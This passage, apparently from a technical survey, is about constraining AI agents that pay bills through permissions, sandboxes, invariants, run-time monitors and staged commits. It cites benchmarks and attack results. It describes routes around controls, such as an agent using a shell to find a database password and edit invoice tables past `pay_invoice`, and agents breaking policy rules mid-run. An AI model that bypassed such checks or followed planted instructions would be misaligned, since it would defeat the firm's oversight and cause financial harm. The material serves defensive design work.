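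*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that turns the user's request into a short-lived certificate. The certificate lists the kinds of action the user asked for, the records involved and the largest permitted effect. The system first hides every tool the certificate doesn't justify, then checks the arguments and expected effect of each call against the certificate. For example, a call to delete record rec-124 fails if the user asked to delete rec-123, and a call to create an entry of $2,350 fails if the user asked for one of $23.50. The certificate can restrict the agent's existing permissions but can't add new ones.

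In a small test of 12 tasks, 7 were attacks or ambiguous requests. Fixed permissions with extra review of high-risk actions allowed one unsafe action in those seven, because such permissions couldn't detect that an amount was larger than the user had requested. Hiding tools without that review allowed two. Checking arguments and effects against the certificate allowed none, even when the agent could see every tool.

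Zhu and Wang supplied those certificates themselves, knowing the right answers. They also ran 306 trials in which language models produced the certificates and chose the actions. No unsafe action took effect, but in 9% to 27% of the attack and mismatch cases the system accepted a draft that went beyond the request. Zhu and Wang later wrote rules to tighten the certificates and applied them to the recorded runs. The rules eliminated the unsafe drafts but also substantially reduced the amount of useful work completed. The check itself therefore appears to work well, with most of the remaining risk coming from misreading the request.

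For the bill-paying agent, a certificate that names invoice 203 would stop a payment on invoice 230. `pay_invoice` can't stop that payment, because the firm's tables don't record which bill the user meant.

### Whether finer permissions are enough

Even permissions that specify the tool, the invoice and the amount can't replace integrity constraints. In the double payment example, suppose `pay_invoice` lacked its check on the open balance. The agent calls `pay_invoice(203, 4800)`, doesn't receive the reply and makes the same call again. The first call is correct and the second is wrong, but a rule that depends only on the tool's name and arguments has to treat them alike because they are identical. Such a rule either lets the vendor receive $9,600 or prevents the agent from paying the bill at all.

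More formally, let *C*(*s*) be the set of calls that lead from state *s* to another valid state. In *s*₀ the invoice is open, and in *s*₁ the firm has already paid it. The call belongs to *C*(*s*₀) but not to *C*(*s*₁), so no fixed set of allowed calls can match both sets.

Progent can change the policy after each payment, but its policy writer gets the payment information from the tool's reply, which never arrived here. An AgentSpec condition could instead read the open balance from the database. The pre-action system in *Before the Tool Call* can't do this because its rules aren't allowed to use outside state, a restriction that keeps each decision fast and repeatable.

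Even a check that reads the balance is weaker outside the procedure than inside it. Two simultaneous payments can both pass an outside check before either changes the balance. The locks in `pay_invoice` prevent this. An outside check also covers only the agents' calls, whereas a check inside `pay_invoice` covers anyone who pays a bill, including the bookkeeper.

A permission check is also limited to allowing or blocking what the agent proposes. With the general tool, the agent may ask to set the open balance of invoice 203 to $4,320. This is correct after a payment of $480 but wrong after one of $4,800, so the monitor needs rules over sequences of calls to check the balance against the payment. `pay_invoice` avoids this problem by making the matching entries itself.

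Some rules depend on what an action does when it runs. In the reconstructed incident where an agent's tests wiped live records, the same tests were harmless when they used a temporary database. A rule based on the command's wording would have blocked both runs or neither.

The table sorts these rules by the information they need.

| Rule | What the check has to know |
|---|---|
| No single payment above $5,000 | The arguments of the call |
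| Pay only the bill the user meant | The arguments and the user's request |
| Never pay more than the firm owes | The current open balance |
| A test run must not change live records | The result of the run |
| Pay only for goods that arrived | A reliable record from outside |

The scheme in *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a permission about as narrow as it can be. It authorizes one exact action, such as a transfer with a fixed sum and recipient, and only while every required piece of evidence is valid and up to date. Each grant works once. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant succeeded. This would stop a retry that reused the old grant, but an agent that obtained a new one could still pay again unless the policy required evidence of the open balance. Wu and colleagues state that the scheme doesn't establish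 that the evidence is true, that the action is what the person intended, or that the outcome is correct. A forged delivery note could therefore satisfy it.

Fine permissions are thus enough for fixed limits on a single call, and they keep the agent to the user's request better than a general procedure does. They don't replace the rules in the lower half of the table. To enforce those rules through permissions, a firm would have to give its permission system access to balances, locks and delivery records, and rewrite most of `pay_invoice` there, where it would protect less.

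### Generality and the shell

The main objection to narrow tools is that they make agents much less useful. Suppose the chair vendor takes back five chairs and credits the firm $600. An agent with SQL could record the credit at once, but an agent with only `pay_invoice` can't record it until somebody writes and certifies an `apply_credit` tool. A large firm has hundreds of such cases, and one reason to use an agent is to avoid programming each of them in advance.

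Tsai and Bagdasarian's experiment gives some idea of how much restrictions can hinder an agent. Both Conseca and the fixed policy that forbade deletion blocked steps that weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file for a summary, and the agent then failed to find another way. The agent was simple and ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Current agents would probably recover from more of these refusals, but even a more capable agent can't record a credit if it has no tool for doing so.

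A shell restores that generality and can undo the protection. If the agent can find the database password on the machine where its shell runs, it can edit the invoice table directly, bypassing the checks in `pay_invoice`. Rules about commands help only partly. *Policy engine* explains that Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, lets users allow, deny or require confirmation for shell commands based on how they begin. A rule that allows commands beginning with `git status` is fairly narrow. One that allows commands beginning with `python` permits any Python program, including one that opens the database, and some users allow whole interpreters in this way. *Before the Tool Call* cites NVIDIA's warning that once an application hands control to another process, it can no longer see what that process does.

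The best reply is to use narrow tools only for protected data and give the agent a sandbox for everything else. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. The bill-paying agent could have a full shell there, with a copy of the invoice table but no password for the live database and no network route to it. It could write any script to find bills that are due or compare prices, then call `pay_invoice` to pay. Clark and Wilson's division between constrained and unconstrained data already allows this, because their rules don't limit what users do with data outside the policy.

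The operating system or network has to enforce the boundary, because a check on tool calls may not detect what a script does. Zhou and Zhang describe such systems, including ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser's web requests, and AgentBound, which confines the programs that provide tools. But these systems can't replace the narrow tool. *Before the Tool Call* describes an agent with a $100 limit that makes a $500 charge. The charge goes through because the sandbox permits the connection to the payment service.

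This arrangement suits work in which the agent does most of its analysis on copies and makes a few standard changes to protected data, but it suits repairs less well. An agent correcting damaged ledger entries must make unforeseen changes to the data the firm most wants to protect. A `pay_invoice` tool can't make those changes, and a tool general enough for any repair would again let the agent write $4,320 where the balance should be zero. The firm can instead let the agent repair a copy, then check the result before replacing the live data with it.

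## Invariants over states, changes and sequences

To check a repaired copy of its ledger, a firm needs a written condition that a correct ledger meets. Computer scientists call such a condition an invariant. It can apply to every valid state of the data, to every valid change, or to a whole sequence of changes.

### Four kinds of rule

The simplest invariants apply to a single state. For example, bookkeepers record each transaction as a matching debit and credit, so in balanced books total debits equal total credits. The table lists this rule and three others that a firm might want for its bills. In the table, *s* is the state before a change and *s*′ is the state after it.

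| Applies to | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| One state | Σ debits(*s*) = Σ credits(*s*) | The books balance. |
| One change | open(*i*, *s*) = 0 ⇒ open(*i*, *s*′) = 0 | A paid invoice never becomes unpaid. |
| Totals | *W*(*v*, *t*) ≤ 5,000, or a second party has approved | *W* is the sum of all payments to vendor *v* in the seven days up to time *t*. It stays within $5,000 unless a second party approves more. |
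| Order | pay(*i*) at step *k* ⇒ receive(*i*) at some step *j* < *k* | Somebody records the goods on invoice *i* before the firm pays for them. |

Balanced books don't guarantee that a change was proper. Suppose the agent mistakes the payment on invoice 203 for a duplicate. It deletes the payment row and adds $4,800 back to both the cash account and the open balance. The books balance before and after, but the bank has already sent the money, and the next payment run will send it again. The second rule prevents this because the open balance rises from zero. (Banks do sometimes return a payment. The firm then adds a new entry for the debt instead of reopening the old one.)

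The last two rules depend on earlier changes. A program can test them on the current tables if the tables include a date for every payment and a row for every delivery. The dates and delivery rows then need the same protection as the money, since an agent that can edit them can get around the rules.

### Preconditions, postconditions and database constraints

A firm can also state what each procedure requires and what it achieves. The computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced the usual notation in 1969. A Hoare triple {*P*} *C* {*Q*} means that if *P* is true before program *C* runs, and *C* finishes, then *Q* is true afterwards. *P* is the precondition and *Q* the postcondition. For a payment of *a* on invoice 203, with an open balance of *o* and cash of *c* beforehand, the triple is:

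```
{ open = o,  cash = c,  0 < a <= o,  a <= c }
    pay_invoice(203, a)
{ open = o - a,  cash = c - a }
```

After the $480 slip, the open balance is $4,320, but the postcondition requires zero. Clark and Wilson's rule C2 is also a triple, {*V*} *T* {*V*}, where *V* means the data are valid. Triples can be chained. If {*P*} *C* {*R*} and {*R*} *D* {*Q*} hold, then {*P*} *C*; *D* {*Q*} also holds. Clark and Wilson's induction uses this step repeatedly.

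A triple guarantees nothing when the precondition is false, so `pay_invoice` tests its preconditions and rejects the call if one fails. Someone also has to show that the triple is true. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes VeriGuard, which does this for policy code written by a language model. A program verifier checks each function against its contract, and the model revises the code until the verifier finds no counterexample. Yu and colleagues note that this gives a stronger guarantee than their own simpler checks but requires a formal contract for every policy.

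A database can enforce some invariants itself, whichever program or agent makes the change. This definition of a payment table contains several:

```
CREATE TABLE payments (
  request_no  integer    NOT NULL UNIQUE,
  invoice_id  integer    NOT NULL REFERENCES deliveries (invoice_id),
  amount      numeric    NOT NULL CHECK (amount > 0 AND amount <= 5000),
  paid_at     timestamp  NOT NULL
);
```

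`CHECK` tests a condition on the values in one row. It can limit a single payment, but in most database systems it can't refer to other rows. `REFERENCES` creates a foreign key, which requires each payment to name an invoice that appears in the delivery table. This enforces the rule about order, because the database rejects a payment until somebody has recorded the delivery. `UNIQUE` rejects a retry that repeats a request number. `NOT NULL` is more important than it looks, because a `CHECK` accepts a row when a missing value makes its result unknown, and a foreign key isn't checked when the reference is blank.

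Rules about changes and totals usually need a trigger, a small program that the database runs whenever a row changes. A trigger can compare the old and new values, so it can block an update that would reopen a paid invoice. It can also read other rows and add up a vendor's payments, though simultaneous payments then require locks like those in `pay_invoice`.

The rule that debits must equal credits also covers several rows. It is briefly broken while a program writes them one at a time, so the database must test it at the end of the transaction. The SQL standard includes a general "assertion" for conditions on the whole database, but few systems implement it.

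### A bill in two payments

The `pay_invoice` procedure prevents wrong act (c), the $9,600 bill settled in two payments, because its limit applies to the whole bill. But the vendor could send two invoices for $4,800 each, perhaps because the agent asked for them. If the firm has $50,000 in cash and pays one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, the tests come out as follows:

| Test | Monday | Tuesday |
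|---|---|---|
| The bill is at most $5,000 | $4,800, passes | $4,800, passes |
| The payment is at most the open balance | $4,800 of $4,800, passes | $4,800 of $4,800, passes |
| The firm has enough cash | $50,000, passes | $45,200, passes |
| The seven-day total for the vendor is at most $5,000 | $4,800, passes | $9,600, fails |

Only the last test uses both payments. On Tuesday, the procedure adds the new $4,800 payment to Monday's and stops unless a second party has approved.

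This rule has gaps too. Two payments eight days apart would pass, and so would two payments on the same day if the vendor appears twice in the vendor table. The rule also delays legitimate payments when a firm orders chairs and desks from the same shop in one week. A longer window would catch more split bills but delay more legitimate payments.

Some rule languages can't express such a total. Temporal logic, the standard notation for rules about order, has operators for "earlier" and "since" but can't add in its basic form. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, makes this point about rates over a rolling window, which need a language that can compute with numbers.

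### What a run-time monitor can enforce

A run-time monitor observes each step of a program and can intervene before a forbidden one. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch the program and halt it. The answer is that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. The argument has three steps:

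1. The monitor observes a single run, so the rule must judge each run on its own. This excludes a rule that a vendor's email must not influence the amount paid, because testing it means knowing what the agent would have done with a different email.
2. The monitor can't observe the future. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor has to halt it, even if later steps would have put things right, because the program might stop before it takes them.
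3. The monitor must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, since otherwise it never intervenes.

A rule *G* is a safety property if every run that breaks it reaches a point after which no continuation can make the run satisfy *G*. Formally, for every run *σ* that breaks *G*, there is an *i* such that *σ*[..*i*], the first *i* steps of *σ*, followed by any continuation *τ* also breaks *G*.

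All four rules in the first table are safety properties if each step is a complete transaction. For example, if the firm pays before recording the delivery, recording it later doesn't change the sequence. "The agent eventually pays every approved bill" is a liveness property, a rule that something good eventually happens. However long a bill has been waiting, the agent might still pay it, so there is never a moment when the monitor should step in. In a similar example Schneider gives from online commerce, a monitor can stop a seller from doing anything except serving a customer who has paid, but it can't make the seller serve the customer.

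Some safety properties also can't be enforced by halting the agent. "Pay every bill within 30 days" is a safety property because a breach is final on day 31, but halting the agent can't prevent the breach because time keeps passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refines Schneider's result by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

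Schneider also notes that a monitor still enforces a rule if it forbids more than the rule does. For example, a monitor that blocks every payment never allows a bad one. A proof that an agent can't break a rule therefore doesn't show that the agent can do its job.

Progent lets the program try another step after a refusal, but according to Schneider, allowing this doesn't enlarge the set of rules that a monitor can enforce. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a partial way around the limit. Its agent must call a `done` function to end the task, and the monitor blocks that call while any obligation remains. "Pay every bill" then becomes "never finish with a bill unpaid", which is a safety property, although the agent can still work forever without paying.

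Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can suppress actions and insert them later, rather than only halt the agent. Suppose an agent records each payment with two separate calls, one for the debit and one for the credit. A monitor that can only halt the agent has to decide immediately whether to allow the debit. If it allows the debit and the agent then stops, the books stay unbalanced. If it halts the agent, the agent can't record any payment. The stronger monitor reports success to the agent but holds back the debit. When the matching credit arrives, the monitor writes both. If the credit never arrives, the books stay as they were. Ligatti and colleagues compare this to a database transaction.

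This method can enforce the rules that Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. These include every safety property, apart from a few degenerate or uncomputable ones, and some liveness properties. An endless run obeys such a rule exactly when it keeps reaching points at which the run so far obeys the rule. Some sensible rules are not renewal properties. Suppose the agent must file a receipt for every payment, and always starts the next payment before it files the last receipt. It eventually files every receipt, but at least one is always missing, so the monitor never reaches a point at which it can release what it is holding.

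The method also works only for actions that the monitor can fake. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. The same applies to a bank transfer if the agent needs the bank's confirmation number for its next step.

### What a check can observe

These results assume that the monitor receives the information its rule depends on. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for holding back an agent's changes until the task can be judged as a whole, gives a general argument for why this assumption is needed. Let *H* be the full history of events and π(*H*) the part of it that a check receives. Suppose that *H* breaks the rule, *H*′ obeys it, and π(*H*) = π(*H*′). The check receives the same information in both cases, so it has no basis for deciding them differently and must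 either allow the bad history or block the good one. Using a more capable model as the check does not solve this if the model receives the same information.

For example, a check that receives only the current call can't detect the double payment. A check that receives all the agent's calls still can't enforce the seven-day total if a bookkeeper paid the same vendor by hand. Even a check with access to every table in the firm can't tell whether a recorded delivery actually happened. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it and prepares a chat message. Whether the message is safe to send depends on where the summary came from, which a check on the message alone can't establish.

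The same limit applies to tests of such checks. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) discusses a rule that every irreversible action on an object needs prior approval for that object. A benchmark can test a check of this rule only if it records the approvals and when they happened.

### Systems that check histories and budgets

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor with three operators for rules about the past. PREVIOUS means that something was true at the last relevant event, ONCE means that something happened at some earlier time, and SINCE means that a condition has held continuously since some event. A rule can restrict each operator to a time window or to events about one object. For the bill-paying agent, a rule using ONCE could require a delivery record for the invoice, and a rule using SINCE could require that nobody has changed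 the vendor's account number since a person last confirmed it.

A policy consists of permits *p*, requirements *r* and prohibitions *f*. The monitor allows a call under this condition:

allow ⇔ (*p*₁ ∨ *p*₂ ∨ …) ∧ (*r*₁ ∧ *r*₂ ∧ …) ∧ ¬(*f*₁ ∨ *f*₂ ∨ …) ∧ no errors

Because of the last term, the monitor blocks a call when data are missing, whereas an SQL `CHECK` would let it through. The monitor also records each call before the tool runs, so a rule against repeating a payment applies to a retry even if the reply to the first attempt was lost.

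Sankar and colleagues wrote the monitor in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that its decisions always match the logical meaning of the policy. They tested it with five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agents made at least 33 policy-violating changes without the monitor and none with it. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when the monitor's refusals included an explanation, but the drop wasn't statistically significant.

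The monitor interfered with ordinary tasks much more on a second benchmark, DTap, where attackers try to misdirect the agent. It reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Sankar and colleagues had given the agents permission to read but not to write, so this result mostly shows the effect of forbidding changes.

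The monitor's language also supports a search for a permitted call close to one the monitor has refused. In Sankar and colleagues' example, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, and the search reduces a proposed 70 to 40. The search found a permitted alternative for 88 of 252 recorded refusals that involved the values in a call. For Tuesday's $4,800 payment, such a search might propose $200, which would satisfy the seven-day limit but leave the vendor owed $4,600. The firm must therefore also state which alternatives serve the user's purpose.

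*Sapien*, by Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), writes a policy for each task, as Conseca does, but its policies describe permitted sequences of calls. If the user asks the agent to refund the person who sent money last week, the agent must first list the transactions. It may then send money only to a sender on that list, and only in a matching amount. A limit on single calls couldn't express this rule, because nobody knows the name or the amount until the agent reads the list.

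Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies by assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent and checking whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark and 62% to 85% on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. A list of allowed tools ruled out about half as many on Toolathlon. The success rate on ordinary tasks stayed within a few percentage points of an unrestricted agent's. Sapien provides safety but not liveness, so it can block forbidden calls but can't prevent a planted instruction from persuading the agent to stop working. Each policy covers only one task, so last Thursday's payment counts toward a seven-day total only if the agent looks it up and the policy uses the result.

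Simultaneous payments are also a problem when several agents share a budget. Zhou and Zhang mention a system called Bounded Agents, which tracks a session's history and budgets and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time.

### Turning written policy into checks

Most firms keep their rules in manuals written for people. Yu and colleagues built a compiler that turns such a manual into checks on tool calls. It first splits the policy into clauses. A language model then proposes checks for each clause, choosing from a fixed list of conditions prepared by people. The model does this five times, and the compiler keeps the checks that a majority of runs propose. Ordinary code looks for checks that can't work.

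Structural defects appeared in 29 of the 79 proposals for an airline's policy and 7 of the 53 for a shop's. For the shop, the model turned a requirement to authenticate the customer first into a check that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could get started. Other proposals required the customer's approval just to look up a flight. After repairs, rejections and the removal of many duplicates, 10 checks remained for the airline and 5 for the shop.

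A check can also run correctly but enforce the wrong rule. A telephone company's policy required a bill to be overdue before the agent sent a payment request. The compiler produced a check that instead blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations in which the agent had completed its task. The check would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. This test requires a record of mostly correct behaviour, and it is better at finding checks that block too much than checks that block too little.

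When the agent only had the policy in its prompt, 66.3% of its changes to the airline's data broke at least one of the clauses that Yu and colleagues scored. With the finished checks in place, 2.6% did. For the shop, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The agent also made fewer changes to the airline's data, 116 instead of 353, yet completed the airline tasks more reliably. The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of a clause about customer confirmation, and a more lenient reading that allows for batches of changes gives 36.8%.

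This ambiguity limits any proof that a translation is right. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the natural standard is that the text and the formal policy agree on every decision in every state the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the text may not settle every decision. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) splits the task into coverage, which means that every relevant requirement in the text has a formal rule, and faithfulness, which means that every formal rule follows from the text. To test faithfulness, a translator who hasn't seen the original text turns each formal rule back into ordinary language, and the system compares the result with the original. This test would probably have exposed the reversed rule about overdue bills. It is less likely to settle what counts as confirmation, because the original clause allows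 both readings.

A formal policy can differ from the written policy it is based on, even after people have reviewed it. Sankar and colleagues had software draft their rules for τ²-bench and then corrected them by hand, which produced 45 rules for 43 tools. They formalised only the parts of the written policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. The monitor stopped every violation of the formal policy, but a language model judge still found breaches of the written policy in 5.6% to 6.5% of conversations, down from 9.7%. The judge also makes mistakes, so the exact rate of remaining breaches is uncertain.

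Schneider had also noted that a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the definition of "send" covers every way the program can send a message. A rule about payments similarly requires the firm to find every tool that can move money, such as one that issues refunds.

### Rules that exist only in the prompt

The alternative to formal checks is to give the agent the policy and rely on it to comply. The best-known tests of this are the τ-bench family. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes τ²-bench, a version in which the agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company under a written policy. Depending on the task, the agent has to refuse the request or make the right change. The score depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the correct state.

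The benchmark has needed repeated corrections. *MAD-OPD* (2026) reports that the release it used included fixes to more than 75 airline and shop tasks. *J-tau* (2026) found that some tasks were still impossible or had no single right answer, and that the way the benchmark combines scores overrates some models. Small differences in score are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

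In a newer banking version, the agent has to find the rules itself among roughly 700 documents. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites published success rates of around 25% for leading models, and about 40% for the best models when they received the right documents at the start. Since even those models failed more often than not, finding the rules was only part of the difficulty.

A score based on the final state can't measure compliance with rules about the order of actions or about conditions that must hold throughout a run. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an account that holds $60 and must never fall below $20. The agent breaks the rule by paying a $60 bill, but later refunds restore the balance, so the final state is fine. The benchmark has 50 tasks based on a payment company's procedures, with 789 documents, some out of date, and 601 business tools.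 A run succeeds only if it reaches the goal, obeys the rules throughout and leaves protected records alone. Ordinary code checks all three from the recorded history.

| Model | Reached the goal | Broke a rule on the way | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 4.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 64.7% | 5.3% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.7% | 9.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.0% | 28.0% | 32.7% |
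| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 83.3% | 0.0% |

The two strongest models rarely broke a rule, and most of their failures came from not finishing the task. Weaker models broke rules much more often, though some of these breaches did no damage. Qwen3.8-27B reached the goal but broke a rule in 14 of 150 runs, and in 8 of those it tried to act before receiving approval and the system refused. But in four runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took the cash reserve below its minimum and later restored it, which a test of the final state would have missed.

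Agents may also fail to follow a rule they can apply correctly when asked. Qin and Zhao (2026), in *R2A-Sales*, tested this by pairing each question with a simulated sales conversation in Chinese that used the same rule and facts. In one pair, GPT-5 mini answered the question correctly, distinguishing a confirmed tuition price from unverified fees. In the conversation, however, it kept offering to check the fees after the customer had declined and asked it to stop selling.

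Across eight models, 90% to 99% of answers to the questions complied with the rule, but only 3% to 17% of conversations both complied and ended safely. This gap is larger than the difference in rule-following alone because the conversations also had to end safely. More directly, 68% to 93% of conversations had a serious violation. Instructions in the prompt didn't reliably help. When Qin and Zhao told Qwen3-8B to check each draft before sending it, 84% of conversations had serious violations, compared with 68% without that instruction.

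These rates are much worse than those of the best models in BizAgentBench, for several likely reasons. Most of the models in R2A-Sales are small or old. Every scored case involves an action that the policy forbids or restricts, and the agent has a sales target that conflicts with the policy. A language model also identified many of the violations, and Qin and Zhao haven't published a comparison of its judgments with human ones. The study is good evidence that knowing a rule doesn't ensure compliance, but it doesn't measure how often current agents break rules at work.

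For a rule like the seven-day total, a formal check is clearly better than a prompt. It takes little effort, and Claude Opus 5 broke a rule in 4% of runs, which even at that rate would be too often for a firm's payments. The case for relying on the model is stronger when nobody can write a formal check for the rule.

### Rules that resist formulation

A firm may tell its agent to pay only reasonable prices, or to act in the customer's interest. People write rules in such terms partly because they can't foresee every case. Any formula that replaces a word like "reasonable" will get some cases wrong. Suppose the firm defines a reasonable price as at most 10% above the last price it paid. If it last paid $100 for a chair, the check rejects a price of $120, even if every vendor has raised prices by 20%. It also accepts $109 when another shop sells the same chair for $80.

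The firm could formalise only the clear cases. It might let the agent pay up to 5% above the last price, forbid it to pay more than double, and have a person decide in between. This works for prices because past invoices give a starting point, but the firm's tables may contain nothing comparable for judging the customer's interest. For example, whether a traveller is better off with a refund or a later flight depends on why they are travelling.

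Another option is to replace a judgment about the result with a rule about procedure. Some rules in R2A-Sales forbid the agent to recommend a product before it has enough information about the customer. With a rule about order, a monitor can check that the agent asked about the customer's needs before recommending a product, but not that it took the answers into account.

Sapien uses a language model for conditions of this kind. A policy can ask the model a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, and give it only the text the question is about. This is more flexible than a formula, and a narrow question is probably easier to answer correctly than a broad one. But Tiffany and colleagues describe this check as a best effort, and it lacks the guarantees of an exact rule. To judge prices, the model would also have to read the vendor's text, and a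 vendor can word an invoice to make a high price seem reasonable.

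## Staging and commit: checking an outcome before it is permanent

A program can stage a change, holding it where it can still be discarded, before committing it, which makes it permanent or visible to others. Between the two steps, a firm can examine what the agent did, such as the repaired copy of a ledger, as well as what it asked to do.

### Approving a call and approving its result

A call can pass every check and still have a bad result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, use the example of an application that approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The agent requests exactly that change, but any of the following can happen:

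- A trigger in the database adds a row to a notification table whenever an invoice changes. The update succeeds, and the database now also contains a notification that nobody approved.
- After the approval but before the update, the firm puts the vendor on a blocklist. The request is the same, but the approval is out of date.
- The request goes to a remote payment service and the reply gets lost. Nobody knows whether to repeat the payment or to start the work that depends on it.

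Zhang and colleagues tested 38 pairs of runs that looked identical beforehand, though one run in each pair had a hidden extra effect. GPT-5.6 Sol, judging only what it could read beforehand, approved 8 of the 38 clean runs and withheld approval from the other 30. Because the paired runs looked identical, it also approved 8 of the bad runs and stopped 30. Any approver with the same information can stop more bad runs only by stopping more clean ones. A check on the results sorted all 76 runs correctly.

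### Prepare, validate, commit

Chen and colleagues divide the staging of an agent's work into three phases. Suppose a user asks the bill-paying agent to pay invoice 203 and email the vendor a payment notice.

1. **Prepare.** The agent's changes go into shadow state, a private version of the data. The agent sees invoice 203 as paid and cash at $45,200, while everyone else still sees $4,800 open and $50,000 in cash. A private copy can't contain a bank transfer or an email, so the system puts these in an outbox, a queue of external actions it hasn't released yet.
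2. **Validate.** A program tests the shadow state and the outbox together. It might check that the books balance, that the outbox contains one transfer of $4,800, and that the email is addressed to the vendor.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the tests pass, the system moves the shadow state into the live tables and releases the outbox. Otherwise, it discards both.

*Agentic Transaction* (2026) gives a similar definition for a whole task, which can commit only if it meets its conditions and preserves all invariants.

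Some problems are easier to handle when a check covers the whole task instead of one call at a time. Suppose eleven invoices of $4,800 are due and the firm has $50,000. Called once per invoice, `pay_invoice` pays ten and rejects the eleventh because only $2,000 is left. The unpaid bill may be the one with the highest late fee. A check on the staged payments finds the $2,800 shortfall before any money leaves, so the firm can choose which bill to postpone.

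The live data may change while the agent works on its copy. If the agent copies the ledger at 9:00, a bookkeeper records a payment at 9:30, and the repaired copy replaces the live ledger at 10:00, the bookkeeper's entry disappears. The system therefore has to lock the live data until the commit, or abort the commit if the data have changed since the agent copied them.

Approvals can go out of date in the same way. Zhang and colleagues' system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the current state of the data and to a single run. It marks the approval as used before the first change takes effect, so a program that crashes and restarts can't use it to pay again. When the researchers removed this protection, a replayed request repeated its external effect in all 20 trials.

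A simpler design checks only the request. In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), for example, an agent proposes to email an invoice to an approver. A policy engine previews the complete request and authorizes exactly that request. Before sending anything, a separate program, the only one with access to the email service, confirms that the authorization matches the request, is recent and hasn't been used. On the AgentDojo benchmark, this design reduced successful attacks on an agent running GPT-4o mini from 31.5% to 0.6% (4 of 629). It also reduced success on ordinary tasks from 70.1% to 60.8%. In all four remaining attacks, the policy permitted an action that was wrong for the task. Previewing a request doesn't help with such errors unless the policy specifies the right recipient or object.

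### A payment whose reply gets lost

`pay_invoice` rejects the second $4,800 payment in wrong act (b), the double payment after a lost reply. But the separate program that sends the firm's payments to the bank can have the same problem. It sends $4,800 and the connection fails. The firm's bank account holds either $50,000 or $45,200, and the program has no confirmation of which. If the first transfer went through, sending another pays the vendor twice. If it didn't, doing nothing leaves the vendor unpaid while the firm's books show the invoice as settled.

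The program can't solve this by keeping better records of its own. If it marks the payment as sent before sending it, a crash between the two steps means the payment never goes out. If it marks the payment afterwards, a crash in between means it sends the payment again when it restarts.

The usual solution is a request number like the one for `pay_invoice`, but here the bank has to reject the repeats. This number, called an idempotency key, stays the same on every retry, so the program can safely send the payment again. The account ends at $45,200 whether or not the first attempt went through. If the bank doesn't support these keys, the program can ask it for recent payments and retry only if this one is missing. This is less reliable because a completed payment may take a while to appear.

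Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested these methods in a simulator that lost replies, delayed updates and applied some changes only partly. When the task was to record an invoice at the highest fault rate, an agent that immediately retried failed calls repeated an effect in 76% of runs. A wrapper that used keys and checked the data before retrying reduced this to 20%. Each agent had only 25 runs, and the prompt told the first one to retry without checking, so the 76% is evidence of what blind retries can do, not of how often agents make them. The final invoice record was correct in 96% of the blind-retry runs, so a test of that record alone would have missed nearly all the repeated effects.

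Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent, the type of action, its contents and the time period. Two genuine instalments of $2,000 on the same invoice could receive the same key if they fell in the same period, and the bank would then ignore the second. A retry in the next period would receive a new key and could make the same payment twice. A firm can avoid both problems by giving each row in its payment table a permanent number and using that as the key.

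### Compensation for effects that nobody can undo

Once the outbox releases a transfer or an email, the system can't roll it back. It can only run a compensating transaction, a new action that makes up for the original as far as possible. If the vendor has received $9,600, the firm records that the vendor owes it $4,800 and asks for the money back. The vendor may take weeks to return it, or refuse. Until the money comes back, the firm has $40,400 instead of $45,200 and can't cover a $42,000 payroll. An email is harder to make up for, because a correction doesn't make the recipient forget the first message.

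The idea comes from databases. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, were concerned with long transactions, which hold on to data and make shorter ones wait. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga, in which each step commits separately. The database guarantees that either all the steps finish or compensating transactions make up for those that did. If *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃ are the steps and *T*₃ fails, the usual sequence is:

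*T*₁, *T*₂, *C*₂, *C*₁

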